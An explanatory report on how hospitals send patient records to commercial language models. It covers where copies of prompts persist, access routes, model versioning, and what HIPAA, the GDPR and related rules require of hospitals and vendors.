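# Sending patient data to commercial language models: approved model versions, data agreements and privacy law

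## What happens to a patient record sent to a commercial model

Large language models are programs that take in text and produce text in reply. Hospitals use them to summarise charts, draft letters and extract facts from clinical notes. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, own the most capable models and run them on their own computers or those of large cloud providers such as Microsoft and Amazon. A hospital that wants to use one of these models usually has to send patients' notes to another company's computers.

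In the United States, the main law on such disclosures is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA). It applies to health providers, health plans and clearinghouses, known as covered entities, and protects the identifiable health information they hold, known as protected health information (PHI). A covered entity and a vendor must sign a business associate agreement (BAA) before the vendor may handle PHI on the entity's behalf. Europe's counterpart, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), applies to all personal data and is stricter about health data.

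Some hospitals already send patient records to commercial models routinely. Duke University's health system in North Carolina runs a record-search tool called Scout. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports 80,465 requests to Scout from 2,635 staff in eleven months, across 37,002 patient records. The median request used about 630,000 tokens (words or parts of words) among the heaviest fifth of users, who made 59% of the requests, and about 390,000 among everyone else. Scout searches a chart in several steps, so the same passage may well pass through the model more than once.

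### One discharge summary

A discharge summary describes a hospital stay for the patient's other doctors. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) compared 292 summaries by physicians at University Medical Centre Groningen, in the Netherlands, with versions that a model wrote from the same charts in 2025. The paper gives enough detail to follow one summary from start to finish.

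Groningen keeps its charts in software from Epic Systems, an American company. An Epic program collected the patient's administrative sex, main problem, problem list, coded events and clinical notes, and put the notes in date order with each author's name and role. It did not collect laboratory results or vital signs separately, so the model received a potassium value, for example, only if someone had typed it into a note. The program then combined this data with instructions that Epic wrote and keeps confidential.

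The hospital then sent the model a request through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another, usually over a network. The request contained the instructions, one patient's notes and a few settings, and was encrypted in transit to Microsoft's Azure cloud, where OpenAI's GPT-4o was running. The model wrote the hospital-course section of the summary in Dutch and returned it to the hospital. Reviewers in the study received the text unedited, but in routine use it appears in the chart as a draft that a clinician must review and edit.

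Mehri and colleagues write that decrypted text stayed within the hospital's digital infrastructure, and that neither Epic nor OpenAI received identifiable data. The claim about OpenAI is consistent with Microsoft's statement that prompts to models it hosts are not available to the model's developer. The claim about infrastructure depends on counting the Azure deployment as the hospital's. An ordinary model cannot summarise encrypted text, so the notes must have been briefly readable in the memory of a machine in Microsoft's cloud. Anyone who reads a similar statement in an approval file should ask which machines it covers.

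Other hospitals run more of their own systems between the patient record and the model. *EHR-MCP* (2025) describes a hospital that copies its record system into a data warehouse every day. A server queries the warehouse on the model's behalf. Requests pass through a gateway, a hospital server that handles traffic for all its language-model applications, and then travel over a private network link to GPT-4.1 on Azure. The neonatal system in *Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation* did every step on one small computer inside the hospital except writing the summary, for which it called OpenAI's own API. These designs make it easier to control and record what leaves the hospital, but they still send the patient's text to an outside model.

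Several organisations are therefore involved in producing one letter. At Groningen they were the health system, the record-software vendor (Epic), the cloud provider (Microsoft) and the model developer (OpenAI). Research often adds a project partner, such as a university group, another hospital or a company, which receives notes for a joint study and may send them to a model through its own account, under that account's contract. HIPAA and the GDPR assign duties by role. Under HIPAA, the hospital is the covered entity and a vendor that handles PHI for it is a business associate. Under the GDPR, the hospital is normally the controller, which decides why and how the data is used, and the vendor is a processor, which acts on the hospital's instructions. In practice, the hospital may not control the model. For example, Epic chose and maintained the model at Groningen, and the research team could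 not swap it for another.

### Where copies remain

The model does not store prompts or replies, but the systems around it keep copies of them. Microsoft describes the models it hosts as stateless, meaning that they retain nothing after a request ends.

The hospital's own copy is the most certain to last. Duke's security office reviewed Scout between January and April 2026 and found that its audit logs needed to be independently verifiable, so the developers began sending every prompt and response to the health system's log store for PHI. Yeh and colleagues give good reasons for keeping such records: staff can recheck a task after a model changes, or find the users whom a defect may have affected. But each entry also duplicates part of a patient's chart. Dhiman (2026), in *HIPAA-Compliant AI Deployment Patterns in Clinical Settings*, recommends switching off or redacting prompt logs that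 contain PHI, but also wants audit records detailed enough to reconstruct the prompts and the accompanying chart text. It is hard to do both, and Duke chose to keep the logs. Dhiman also lists places where copies are easy to overlook, such as telemetry, the test sets that staff assemble for evaluation, and vector stores, which are searchable indexes that programs build from clinical text.

Application state is the data a vendor must store for a feature to work. OpenAI's API keeps uploaded files until the customer deletes them, and its main interface for new applications stores responses for 30 days by default, according to a data-controls page that OpenAI has updated since mid-October 2026. Anthropic keeps batch jobs for 29 days. A programmer can create such copies unintentionally by choosing a convenient feature or leaving a default unchanged.

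Vendors also screen traffic for misuse, which can create another copy of the record. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and replies, for up to 30 days. Microsoft stores less, according to its page last revised in October 2025. Its automated checks do not save the text, but the system sets aside a sample for human review when it detects signs of abuse. Anthropic does not keep conversations by default for most models, but it may hold flagged ones for up to two years, according to its *API and data retention* (version from November 2026 or later).

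Screening also leaves safety metadata, the labels that a classifier attaches to a request. OpenAI defines this metadata separately in its guide for HIPAA customers, and it includes the type of classifier and the date. A label contains much less information than a clinical note, but it can still reveal something, for example if it records that a request from a psychiatric clinic triggered a self-harm classifier.

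When many requests begin with the same text, the vendor can answer faster by briefly caching the intermediate numbers the model computed from that text. OpenAI may keep these numbers, encrypted, for up to 24 hours on the machines that run the model, while Anthropic keeps them in memory until they expire. Developers can also send Anthropic's API a template that fixes the form of the answer. Anthropic caches the template separately from the conversation for up to 24 hours after its last use, without the protections it gives to PHI in messages. PHI in a template, such as a list of one patient's drugs as the permitted answers, would therefore lack those protections.

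The last copies are in backups, which are the hardest to see from outside. Hospitals back up the systems that hold charts and logs, so anything copied into either is also stored elsewhere. Deletion does not always take effect at once. OpenAI's policy for its Assistants interface, which it shut down in August 2026, was to remove objects from its servers 30 days after a customer deleted them and to keep everything else indefinitely.

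Vendors will agree to shorten some of these periods or turn off some of these stores, but an agreement about one store may not cover another. For example, under OpenAI's modified abuse monitoring, OpenAI keeps customer content out of the monitoring logs, but the customer may still be saving the same content as application state.

### Four ways to reach the same model

Whether a hospital may use ChatGPT or Claude with patient data depends partly on how it gets access to the model. The same model can be available through a consumer app, a business workspace, the developer's API and a cloud provider's platform, each with its own terms.

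OpenAI's consumer app is ordinary ChatGPT. ChatGPT for Healthcare is a workspace that an organisation buys for its staff. A BAA covers only some of its functions and excludes, for example, tasks that start automatically when something happens in a connected app. For the API, OpenAI's *HIPAA eligible products and functionality* requires a signed BAA and, unless OpenAI specifies otherwise, one of its special retention settings. On Azure, the hospital deals with Microsoft, which runs OpenAI's models separately from OpenAI's own services.

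It is harder to tell who processes data sent to Claude, because that depends on how the customer reaches the model. Anthropic is the data processor when a customer uses Anthropic's API or Microsoft's Foundry platform. On Amazon's cloud, Amazon is the processor for Claude on Bedrock, but Anthropic is the processor for Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic's arrangements for PHI do not cover. If a hospital's approval form said only "Claude, via Amazon", it would not show who holds the data or whether PHI may be sent there.

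*AI Chatbots and HIPAA* (2026), from the law firm Holland & Hart, advises providers to confirm that a BAA is in force for the specific product tier and environment they use.

### Fixed versions and moving aliases

The model name in an API request may identify a fixed version, often called a snapshot, which stays the same for as long as the vendor offers it. It may instead be an alias, a label that the vendor moves to newer snapshots over time. OpenAI's `chat-latest` is an alias, and OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records four new targets for it between 24 June and 24 November 2026. OpenAI recommends other models for production use. A hospital that tested a task on `chat-latest` in June and left the name in its code would have been using a different snapshot by August.

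You can't reliably tell from a model name whether it is an alias or a snapshot. In Anthropic's catalogue, `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for a dated snapshot, while `claude-sonnet-4-6` is itself a snapshot. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that the company dropped dates from its names with the 4.6 generation. Publications can also be imprecise about versions. The Groningen paper's methods section gives the model as GPT-4o, but OpenAI's data-controls page lists two dated snapshots under that name.

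A model's behaviour can change even when its version is fixed. Anthropic keeps the weights (the numbers that training produced) constant for each model name, but warns that changes to the surrounding software, including the router and the safety classifiers, can slightly alter results. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI repaired a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna received images. It kept the same model names and advised customers who send images to run their evaluations again. An approval therefore needs to record the exact version and include a way to detect changes in results.

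### Training, retention and review

Three things can happen to a record after the model replies, and people often mistake an assurance about one for an assurance about all three. The vendor may train a model on the text, which changes the model's weights and creates a risk that fragments will appear in replies to other users. It may retain the text, which leaves a copy that a thief could steal or a court could demand. Or its staff may read the text, usually to check whether a customer has broken the rules.

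OpenAI has not trained on API data since March 2023 unless the customer opts in, but it stores monitoring logs by default. Microsoft also rules out training without the customer's permission, but its employees may read prompts that its abuse system has flagged. If Microsoft approves a customer for modified monitoring, it does not store the customer's prompts for monitoring or have employees read them, though software may still check each prompt as it arrives. Groningen had switched off human review by outside parties.

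The number of different arrangements for storing and reviewing data is growing. OpenAI now has one in which it stores content in encrypted form and keeps it from human reviewers unless the law requires otherwise. In August 2026 it previewed automated checks that look for patterns across many requests without giving its staff access to the text. A promise not to train on customer data is compatible with nearly all of these arrangements, so it tells a hospital little about how its data will be stored or reviewed.

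### When the patient does the pasting

HIPAA usually does not protect a discharge summary that a patient copies into a consumer chatbot. The US Department of Health and Human Services, which enforces the law, explained why for health apps in *Does a HIPAA covered entity that fulfills an individual's request to transmit*, published in April 2019. Once an app that is neither a covered entity nor a business associate receives a record at the patient's direction, HIPAA no longer protects that copy, and the hospital is not liable for what the app does with it. If the hospital itself provides the app, HIPAA can apply and the hospital can be liable. HIPAA does apply when a clinician pastes the summary into the same chatbot for work, because the clinician's employer is a covered entity. The employer is then disclosing protected health information to a company that has not signed a business associate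 agreement.

The company's own policy is then the patient's main protection. OpenAI does not train its foundation models on records that people sync to the health section of ChatGPT, but it may use conversations that refer to those records, depending on the user's settings. In January 2026, Sara Geoghegan, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group unrelated to Epic Systems, objected that sharing records this way removes their HIPAA protection (remarks reposted by EPIC, 2026). She is right about the copy in ChatGPT, but HIPAA still protects the hospital's copy. She also argued that a company bound only by its own promises can change them at any time. This is true, although the Federal Trade Commission may pursue a company that breaks promises it has made.

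A hospital or research project cannot rely on a company's settings page alone. Whoever approves the use has to establish that the disclosure is lawful, that a signed contract covers the product, route, features and retention settings in use, and that this version of the model is fit for the task.

A system can meet legal and contractual requirements and still be unfit for clinical use. In April 2026, the month Scout received its security approval, Duke clinicians testing a discharge-summary task found that the model sometimes misread doses written out in prose and added them up wrongly. The results looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew the conventions of clinical notes could spot the errors. At Groningen, both reviewers trusted 249 of the model's 292 summaries, compared with 279 of the physicians'.

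The sections that follow take the evidence kind by kind, beginning with the legal texts.

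## What United States law requires

HHS first issued HIPAA's privacy rules in December 2000 and has not rewritten them for AI. The Congressional Research Service's overview, *The HIPAA Privacy Rule* (2026), traces them to the statute's "Administrative Simplification" provisions, which Congress hoped would make the health system cheaper to run. The rules are in Parts 160 and 164 of Title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The Privacy Rule covers who may use or receive PHI and for what purpose, the Security Rule covers how organisations must protect electronic PHI, and the Breach Notification Rule covers what they must do after a breach.

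The HHS page listing its HIPAA guidance, last reviewed in April 2026, covers telehealth, workplace wellness programmes and online tracking, but has no document on AI. Hospitals and their lawyers therefore have to work from the general rules and from HHS's 2016 guidance on cloud computing.

### Why a model vendor is a business associate

Section 160.103 defines a business associate, in the main case, as someone outside the covered entity's workforce who creates, receives, maintains or transmits PHI on its behalf for a regulated function, such as data analysis or quality assurance. When a hospital asks a vendor's model to draft a discharge summary, the vendor receives PHI because the prompt contains the patient's notes, and creates PHI because the draft describes the patient, though either would be enough.

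A model vendor that offers zero data retention still falls within the definition of a business associate. HHS exempts "conduits", such as postal services and internet providers, which carry information and store it at most briefly in transit. A model vendor does more than carry the text, because it processes it and composes a reply.

A vendor that stores encrypted PHI without holding the key is still a business associate under HHS's *Guidance on HIPAA and Cloud Computing* (2016), because encryption does not prevent the data from being lost or corrupted. The customer and the vendor may divide the security work. For example, if only the customer controls who can view the data, the customer's access controls may be enough for both. The vendor must still analyse its own risks and control who can use its administrative tools. These rules for vendors without a key matter mainly for storage around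 a model, such as encrypted files and logs, since the machine that runs an ordinary model has to read the unencrypted prompt.

The cloud guidance also covers a vendor that does not know it holds PHI, which is roughly the position of a chatbot company when a doctor pastes in a patient note. Once the vendor finds out, it must either comply with HIPAA or securely return the data, or destroy it if the customer agrees. It has a defence against penalties if it corrects the problem within 30 days of when it knew or should have known about it. This defence does not cover the hospital, which broke the rules when its doctor sent the note without a BAA in place.

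HHS does not regard a researcher who receives PHI for a study as a business associate, because research is not one of the functions that the definition covers. For example, a hospital may lawfully give notes to a university team that is not part of any covered entity. If the team sends the notes to a model, the vendor is working for the university, and HIPAA does not require a BAA between them. The limits on what the team can do with the notes come from the terms of their release, such as the patients' authorisation or a data use agreement. However, many academic medical centres are covered entities themselves, so a research team needs to know which legal body holds its data before it concludes that no BAA is required.

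### What the agreement must contain

Section 164.504(e) lists the terms of a BAA:

- The contract states how the vendor may use and disclose PHI, and the vendor goes no further unless a law requires it.
- The vendor uses appropriate safeguards and complies with the Security Rule.
- The vendor reports any use or disclosure outside the contract that it learns of, including breaches.
- The vendor binds its subcontractors to the same restrictions.
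- The vendor makes PHI available so that patients can see and correct their records, and keeps the information needed to account for certain disclosures.
- If the vendor takes over one of the hospital's own Privacy Rule duties, it follows the rules that bind the hospital.
- The vendor opens its records on the use of PHI to HHS.
- When the contract ends, the vendor returns or destroys the PHI if feasible. If not, it continues to protect the data and uses it only for whatever makes return or destruction infeasible.
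- The hospital may end the contract if the vendor violates a material term.

HIPAA does not require a business associate agreement (BAA) to set a maximum retention period, specify a storage region or model version, or give the customer a right to inspect the vendor's systems. A BAA that meets every legal requirement can still allow the vendor to keep prompts for 30 days. HHS confirms in its cloud guidance that HIPAA does not require a vendor to show customers its security documents or let them audit it, although a customer can negotiate for either.

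Training is not on the list either, but the general limits on use apply to it. A BAA may not authorise a vendor to use PHI in ways the hospital itself lawfully could not, except to combine data from several covered entities to analyse their operations, or for the vendor's own "proper management and administration". HHS has not settled whether the second exception covers training AI models. A vendor might argue that improving its model is part of managing its business, but that would stretch the phrase a long way, since almost any commercial use could then qualify.

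A de-identification clause gives the vendor a clearer route to training on patient notes. HHS treats de-identifying PHI as a use of it, so the vendor needs permission in the contract. With that permission, the vendor may de-identify the notes and train on the result, because HIPAA no longer applies to de-identified data. A hospital that wants to prevent this has to check the contract for a de-identification clause as well as the sentence on training.

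The same duties apply to subcontractors. Suppose a hospital buys a note-drafting tool from a start-up, and the tool calls a large vendor's model. The hospital signs a BAA with the start-up, and the start-up signs one with the model vendor. The hospital doesn't need a contract with the model vendor, because under rules HHS revised in 2013 the vendor is itself a business associate. The start-up cannot give the model vendor wider rights to the data than it has itself. If the hospital forbids product development with its data, the start-up cannot accept model terms that allow it. The model vendor reports any breach to the start-up, which reports it to the hospital.

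HHS can penalise business associates directly for misusing PHI, violating the Security Rule, or failing to report a breach or sign agreements with their own subcontractors. If the hospital learns of a pattern of violations by its vendor, it must take reasonable steps to end them and, if those fail, terminate the contract where feasible. It does not have to supervise the vendor day to day.

### Lawful purposes

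A hospital that has signed a BAA still needs a purpose that the Privacy Rule permits before it can lawfully disclose PHI to a vendor, because the BAA only extends the hospital's own permission to the vendor. Hospitals may use PHI without the patient's authorisation for treatment, payment and health care operations, which include quality assessment and staff training. Drafting a discharge summary counts as treatment, and assigning billing codes counts as payment.

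Using PHI for research needs a separate legal basis, usually the patient's written authorisation or a waiver from an institutional review board (the committee that approves research on people) or a privacy board. To grant a waiver, the board must find that the study poses no more than minimal risk to privacy and could not practicably go ahead without the waiver or without the PHI. The board also needs a plan to destroy identifiers at the earliest opportunity and written assurances that the PHI will not be passed to others. A team that adds a commercial model partway through a study may therefore be outside the terms of its waiver, even if its hospital has a BAA with the vendor.

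Whether a use counts as operations or research depends on its primary purpose. If a quality team runs 5,000 old notes through a model to find missed infections and improve the hospital's own care, that is operations, and the team may later publish what it found. If the team's main aim from the start is to produce general knowledge, the same 5,000 requests are research. The vendor, contract and settings might be identical in both cases, so the hospital has to record the purpose as well as the product when it approves a use.

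Psychotherapy notes that a therapist keeps separate from the rest of the chart have stronger protection. Most uses of them require the patient's authorisation, even when another clinician needs them to treat the patient.

### How much of the chart to send

Under section 164.502(b), a covered entity or business associate must make reasonable efforts to limit PHI to the minimum necessary for the purpose. A hospital may not send a whole medical record unless it can specifically justify the need for all of it.

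The treatment exemption from HIPAA's minimum necessary rule is narrower than many people assume. It covers only disclosures to, and requests by, a health care provider for treatment. If a surgeon at another hospital asks for a patient's chart in order to operate, the rule does not apply. A model vendor is not a health care provider, so on the plain wording, a hospital that sends a chart to a vendor to draft a summary for its own doctor still has to consider how much of the chart the task needs. It is also reasonable to argue that the vendor is only the doctor's tool and the request is really the doctor's, but no HHS guidance on AI confirms this. A hospital can guard against this uncertainty with little effort by recording why it sends what it sends.

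Duke's Scout, which answers questions by searching a patient's chart, shows why this is difficult. Nobody can know in advance which note contains the answer, so there is a good argument for letting the tool search widely. The argument is weaker for a tool that writes a referral letter about a knee. The same duty also requires the hospital to decide which groups of employees need which kinds of PHI, and a search tool should not show a billing clerk notes that the record system would have hidden.

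### Security and risk analysis

The Security Rule requires each covered entity and business associate to analyse the risks to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of its electronic PHI and reduce them to a reasonable level, but it prescribes few specific technologies. For a model, the hospital would first trace where the PHI goes, including the prompt, the vendor's monitoring store, any uploaded files, its own logs and the backups. It would then list what could go wrong in each place and estimate how likely and how harmful each failure would be. It would choose controls based on this analysis, record its reasons and revise the analysis when the system changes.

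Some controls, including encryption under the present rule, are "addressable", meaning that an organisation may adopt an equivalent, or go without, if it documents why the standard measure is not reasonable in its circumstances. The rule also requires a way to record and examine activity in systems that hold PHI. It doesn't explicitly require a hospital to keep every prompt, so Duke went further than the wording requires by logging them all.

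The Security Rule does not mention model versions. The nearest requirement is section 164.308(a)(8), under which an organisation must re-evaluate its security when its environment or operations change. A new version with different retention rules would be such a change. The rule defines "integrity" as data not having been altered or destroyed without authority, so a hospital can comply while using a model that writes poor summaries. A new version that only made more mistakes about drug doses would therefore probably not require a re-evaluation.

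HHS does not certify any person or product as compliant with the Privacy Rule, so a "HIPAA compliant" badge on a vendor's website is a claim by the vendor or by a private firm it paid. HIPAA also does not require zero data retention, though a vendor may require it before accepting PHI. Shorter retention reduces the amount of data a thief could take, so it belongs in the risk analysis as one control among others.

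### When PHI goes astray

The Breach Notification Rule treats any use or disclosure of PHI that the Privacy Rule forbids as a breach, unless the organisation can show a low probability that the PHI was compromised. The organisation must consider at least four factors: what the PHI contained and how easily it identifies the patient, who received it, whether anyone actually acquired or viewed it, and how far the risk has since been reduced.

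When a doctor pastes a patient's note into a company's consumer chatbot, the hospital must presume that a breach has occurred. Encryption in transit does not change this, because the company decrypts the text when it arrives. There is an exception if the recipient could not reasonably have retained the information, but a chatbot that saves conversations by default does not qualify. The hospital could argue against the presumption on the grounds that the doctor deleted the chat and the company has confirmed nobody read it. If that argument fails, the hospital must notify the patient without unreasonable delay and no later than 60 days after discovering the breach. If the breach affects 500 or more patients, the hospital must notify HHS at the same time. It must also notify the news media if more than 500 of those patients live in one state.

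A business associate must report its own breaches to the covered entity within 60 days. Many contracts set a shorter deadline, because a hospital that learns of a breach two months later would struggle to respond effectively.

### Taking the identifiers out

A hospital can avoid most of these duties by sending notes that no longer identify anyone. HIPAA recognises two methods of de-identification, and section 164.514 defines both.

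Under safe harbor, the hospital must remove 18 kinds of identifier of the patient and the patient's relatives, employers and household members: names; places smaller than a state; dates other than the year, and ages over 89; telephone numbers; fax numbers; email addresses; Social Security numbers; medical record numbers; health plan numbers; account numbers; certificate and licence numbers; vehicle identifiers; device identifiers; web addresses; IP addresses; biometric identifiers such as voiceprints; full-face photographs; and any other unique number, characteristic or code. The hospital may keep the first three digits of a postal code if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover. It must also have no actual knowledge that someone could identify the patient from what remains.

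The last of the 18 items is hard to satisfy in free text. In its 2012 guidance on de-identification, HHS gives the example of a record that lists the patient's occupation as "current President of State University". A program that searches for names and numbers would miss that phrase. But HHS does not require removing the names of doctors and other staff, so a note may keep its author's name.

Expert determination requires a person with suitable statistical knowledge and experience to conclude that the risk of an expected recipient identifying a patient, using the data and other reasonably available information, is very small. The expert must also document the methods and results. HHS sets no number for "very small" and requires no particular degree. Experts often limit their findings to a few years because the available information changes. This method can preserve details that safe harbor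 would remove, but the finding holds only for the recipients and conditions the expert considered, so an opinion about sharing notes with a university partner does not automatically cover sending them to a model company.

A hospital may also replace a name with a code and restore the name when the model's reply comes back. Under safe harbor, it may not disclose how it matches codes to people or derive a code from information about the patient, so a scrambled medical record number would not qualify.

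If a hospital uses a commercial model to find and remove the identifiers, the vendor receives the original note. The hospital therefore needs a BAA with the vendor for that step, whatever happens to the cleaned text afterwards.

To create a limited data set, a hospital removes 16 direct identifiers but may keep full dates, ages, towns and postal codes. Researchers value the dates because a course of treatment makes little sense without them. The data set is still PHI. The hospital may disclose it only for research, public health or health care operations, so a limited data set cannot be used to have a model write a summary for treatment. The recipient must agree to a data use agreement (DUA) in which it promises not to identify or contact the patients and to bind its agents to the same terms.

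| Form of the notes | What the hospital removes | Permitted purposes | Contract for a vendor working for the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHI | Whatever the task does not need | Treatment, payment and operations; research with authorisation or a waiver | BAA |
| Limited data set | 16 direct identifiers | Research, public health and operations | DUA is enough if the vendor performs an operations task and receives nothing else |
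| De-identified by safe harbor | 18 kinds of identifier | Any | None under HIPAA |
| De-identified by expert determination | Whatever the expert finds necessary | Any | None under HIPAA, subject to the expert's conditions |

Under HIPAA, whether patient data counts as de-identified depends on the method used and, for safe harbor, also on the hospital's knowledge, both assessed at the time of release. Experiments are needed to determine whether software reliably finds the identifiers and whether newer models can identify people from the remaining data.

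### The rule of November 2026

HHS published a large revision of the Privacy Rule on 19 November 2026. It takes effect on 19 January 2027, according to the Government Accountability Office's report to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services* (December 2026). Covered entities then have 180 days to comply.

The revision's new permission to disclose PHI without authorisation does not cover disclosures to companies that supply general-purpose models. It covers disclosures to social services agencies, community organisations, home-based care providers and similar bodies that help to coordinate one person's care. Gayed (2026), in *HHS Just Halved the Wait for Your Medical Records*, an investment newsletter, places the permission at section 164.506(c)(6).

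The other part concerns the minimum-necessary rule. According to the law firm Fenwick, HHS's 2021 proposal would have added an exception for care coordination and case management. In mid-2026 another firm, Davis Wright Tremaine, thought the final rule might include an exception for disclosures involving health plans. The proposed exception covered disclosures to, or requests by, health plans and providers. A model vendor is neither, so an exception in that form would not let a hospital send it more of the chart. A health plan relying on the exception for its own exchanges would need to check the final wording.

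Hospitals will also have 15 days instead of 30 to answer a patient's request for records, which affects vendors indirectly. Patients have a right to records used to make decisions about them, wherever the hospital keeps them, so hospitals will have to decide whether to include stored AI summaries and logs.

Contracts have a longer transition period. HIPAA Path's *15-Day HIPAA Access Deadline*, a checklist from a compliance directory, explains that a BAA that meets the current rules and was signed before 19 November 2026 can stay in place until January 2028 at the latest. But a hospital that changes the contract between January and July 2027 loses the extra time. Adding a new AI product to an old agreement in spring 2027 could therefore bring the deadline forward.

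On 18 June 2025, a federal court in Texas vacated most of a 2024 rule on reproductive health records, according to HHS's *Regulatory Initiatives*. The rule had restricted disclosures to people investigating lawful reproductive care. This matters for anyone who stores prompts, because investigators may also seek a patient's history from those logs.

### The proposed Security Rule

In January 2025 HHS proposed a much more prescriptive Security Rule. It would remove most of the flexibility organisations have over "addressable" controls and require encryption and multi-factor authentication, with limited exceptions. Organisations would have to keep an inventory of their technology and a map of how electronic PHI moves through it, and update both at least once a year.

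The proposal would also require covered entities to obtain written verification, at least every 12 months, that each vendor has put the required technical safeguards in place. Currently, they can rely on the promises in the BAA. The verification would include an analysis by someone with suitable expertise and a certificate that the analysis was accurate. Vendors would also have to tell customers within 24 hours of activating a contingency plan. Large AI companies could probably issue one certificate to all their customers, but a small company that builds on their models would have to produce its own and collect theirs.

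In its commentary on the proposal, HHS wrote that HIPAA protects electronic PHI in training data, prediction models and algorithm data that a regulated organisation maintains. HHS expected organisations to include AI software that handles PHI in their inventories, and to consider in their risk analysis what data the software can reach and who receives its output. The inventory would record each asset's version. This would be the closest HIPAA has come to addressing model versions, though the proposal does not specify whether the "version" of a hosted model means its exact snapshot.

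Compliance newsletters sometimes present the proposal as settled. CCSB's *HIPAA Update* (2026) says the proposal establishes these protections and adds that AI tools must use encrypted internal servers. Current HIPAA rules do not require this, and the 2016 cloud guidance expressly allows hospitals to use outside providers under a BAA.

HHS had planned to finish the rule in May 2026, but the law firm Alston & Bird (2026) reported in July that HHS had postponed it until July 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine noted that HHS had also moved the rule from the "final rule stage" to "long term actions", and expects only the less controversial parts to survive. For now, hospitals that want yearly verification from an AI vendor have to get it by contract.

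### Stricter federal and state rules

HIPAA sets a minimum, and stricter laws apply on top of it. 42 CFR Part 2 protects the records of federally assisted programmes that treat substance use disorders. Some of its duties extend to anyone who receives those records, including business associates, according to Thomson Reuters' *HHS Issues Updated Model Notices of Privacy Practices*. These programmes generally need the patient's written consent to disclose records, although a 2024 amendment allows one consent to cover all future treatment, payment and operations. The HIPAA Journal, a trade publication, gives 16 February 2026 as the deadline for complying with that amendment. Fenwick advises covered entities to check whether their BAAs and subcontractor terms need changes for Part 2 records. For an AI tool, that means finding out whether the charts it reads contain such records. State law can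 also bind the vendor directly. Texas defines "covered entity" broadly enough to include many businesses that only store or analyse PHI, and since January 2026 it has required health records to stay physically in the United States, even when a cloud company holds them. HIPAA gives patients no right to sue, but in California they can sue over the negligent release of medical information and recover $1,000 each without proving harm.

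### Companies outside HIPAA's reach

Critics, including EPIC in its objection to ChatGPT's health section, argue that HIPAA's protection depends on who holds a record, regardless of how sensitive the record is. The November 2026 rule may lead more patients to move copies of their records out of that protection. *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the rule requires hospitals to let patients move their electronic records free of charge into a "personal health application", defined as a consumer-directed app that no covered entity or business associate manages.

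Defenders of the current rules can answer that patients are entitled to send their records wherever they like, and that other laws then apply. For example, the Federal Trade Commission's Health Breach Notification Rule requires many health apps to tell users about unauthorised disclosures. Washington State's My Health My Data Act requires consent for many uses of health data outside HIPAA and lets consumers sue. Extending HIPAA to every company that receives health information would also cover email providers and search engines, for which its rules on treatment and payment make little sense.

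Some protections apply to health data outside HIPAA, but they are weaker. The Federal Trade Commission mostly acts after harm has occurred, and Washington State's law protects only the state's residents and people whose health data companies collect there. This gap matters less for a hospital's own use, because a vendor that handles its PHI is a business associate whether or not it wants to be. Even then, HIPAA's protection ends once the vendor has de-identified the notes with the hospital's permission, and what the vendor may do with them afterwards depends on its contract with the hospital.

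## What European and British law requires

European law protects a patient's record whoever holds it. When a patient in Lyon copies a discharge summary into a consumer chatbot, the GDPR makes the chatbot company responsible for that copy. Under HIPAA, such a copy would usually no longer be protected. The GDPR has applied in the EU since May 2018 and in Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway since July 2018. It covers personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable person.

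Each country has a supervisory authority that enforces the GDPR and can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. These authorities sit on the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), whose guidelines show how they will read the law but do not bind the courts. Britain kept its own version, the UK GDPR, when it left the EU.

### Two permissions for one note

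The GDPR sets two conditions that a hospital must meet before it can send a patient's note to a model vendor. Article 6 requires one of six legal bases for any use of personal data. A public hospital usually relies on its public task under national law, and a private one may rely on its contract with the patient. *Article 9 Processing of special categories of personal data* prohibits the use of health data unless one of ten exceptions applies.

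The exception for care covers diagnosis, treatment and the management of health services. It must be based on EU or national law or a contract with a health professional, and someone bound by professional secrecy must process the data or be responsible for the processing. The research exception must also be based on EU or national law, and that law must be proportionate to the aim and protect the people whose data is used.

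| Use of the note | Usual basis under Article 6 | Usual exception under Article 9 |
|---|---|---|
| A model drafts a summary for the treating doctor | Public task, or contract with the patient | Care |
| A quality team checks old notes for missed infections | Public task, or legitimate interests at a private hospital | Management of health services |
| A university studies the notes | Public task, legitimate interests or consent | Research, or explicit consent |
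| A vendor trains its general-purpose model on the notes | Legitimate interests, if they outweigh the patients' | Rarely any except explicit consent |

The GDPR usually does not require hospitals to get a patient's consent to use their data for care, though hospitals often assume it does. Consent can also be a weak legal basis, because a sick patient may not feel free to refuse and must be able to withdraw it at any time. Research ethics rules or medical secrecy may still require consent where the GDPR does not, so a research team can hold a signed consent form and rely on a different legal basis under the GDPR.

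The GDPR also limits the hospital to the data necessary for the task. Unlike HIPAA's minimum necessary rule, this limit has no exemption for treatment, so a European hospital must be able to justify how much text it sends, even for a patient's own care.

Patients also have a right to know who receives their data. In a 2023 case about the Austrian postal service, the EU's Court of Justice held that people who ask are generally entitled to the names of the actual recipients, not just a list of categories. A hospital should therefore be able to name the companies that received a patient's notes, which is difficult if it knows only the name of its record software.

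### The contract with the vendor

Article 28 of the GDPR requires a data processing agreement (DPA) between the hospital, as controller, and the vendor, as processor, that sets out what the vendor will do with the data, for how long and for what purpose. The vendor may act only on the hospital's documented instructions, must keep the data secure and confidential, and must help the hospital answer patients' requests about their data and report breaches. The hospital has 72 hours to report most breaches to its supervisory authority, compared with 60 days under HIPAA, so it needs to hear from the vendor quickly.

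A DPA must give the hospital some rights that a BAA can omit. The vendor must supply the information needed to show compliance and allow audits, including inspections. A BAA includes these terms only if the parties negotiate them. When the service ends, the hospital chooses whether the vendor deletes or returns the data, and the vendor may keep a copy only if EU or national law requires it. A BAA can let the vendor keep data that it cannot feasibly return or destroy.

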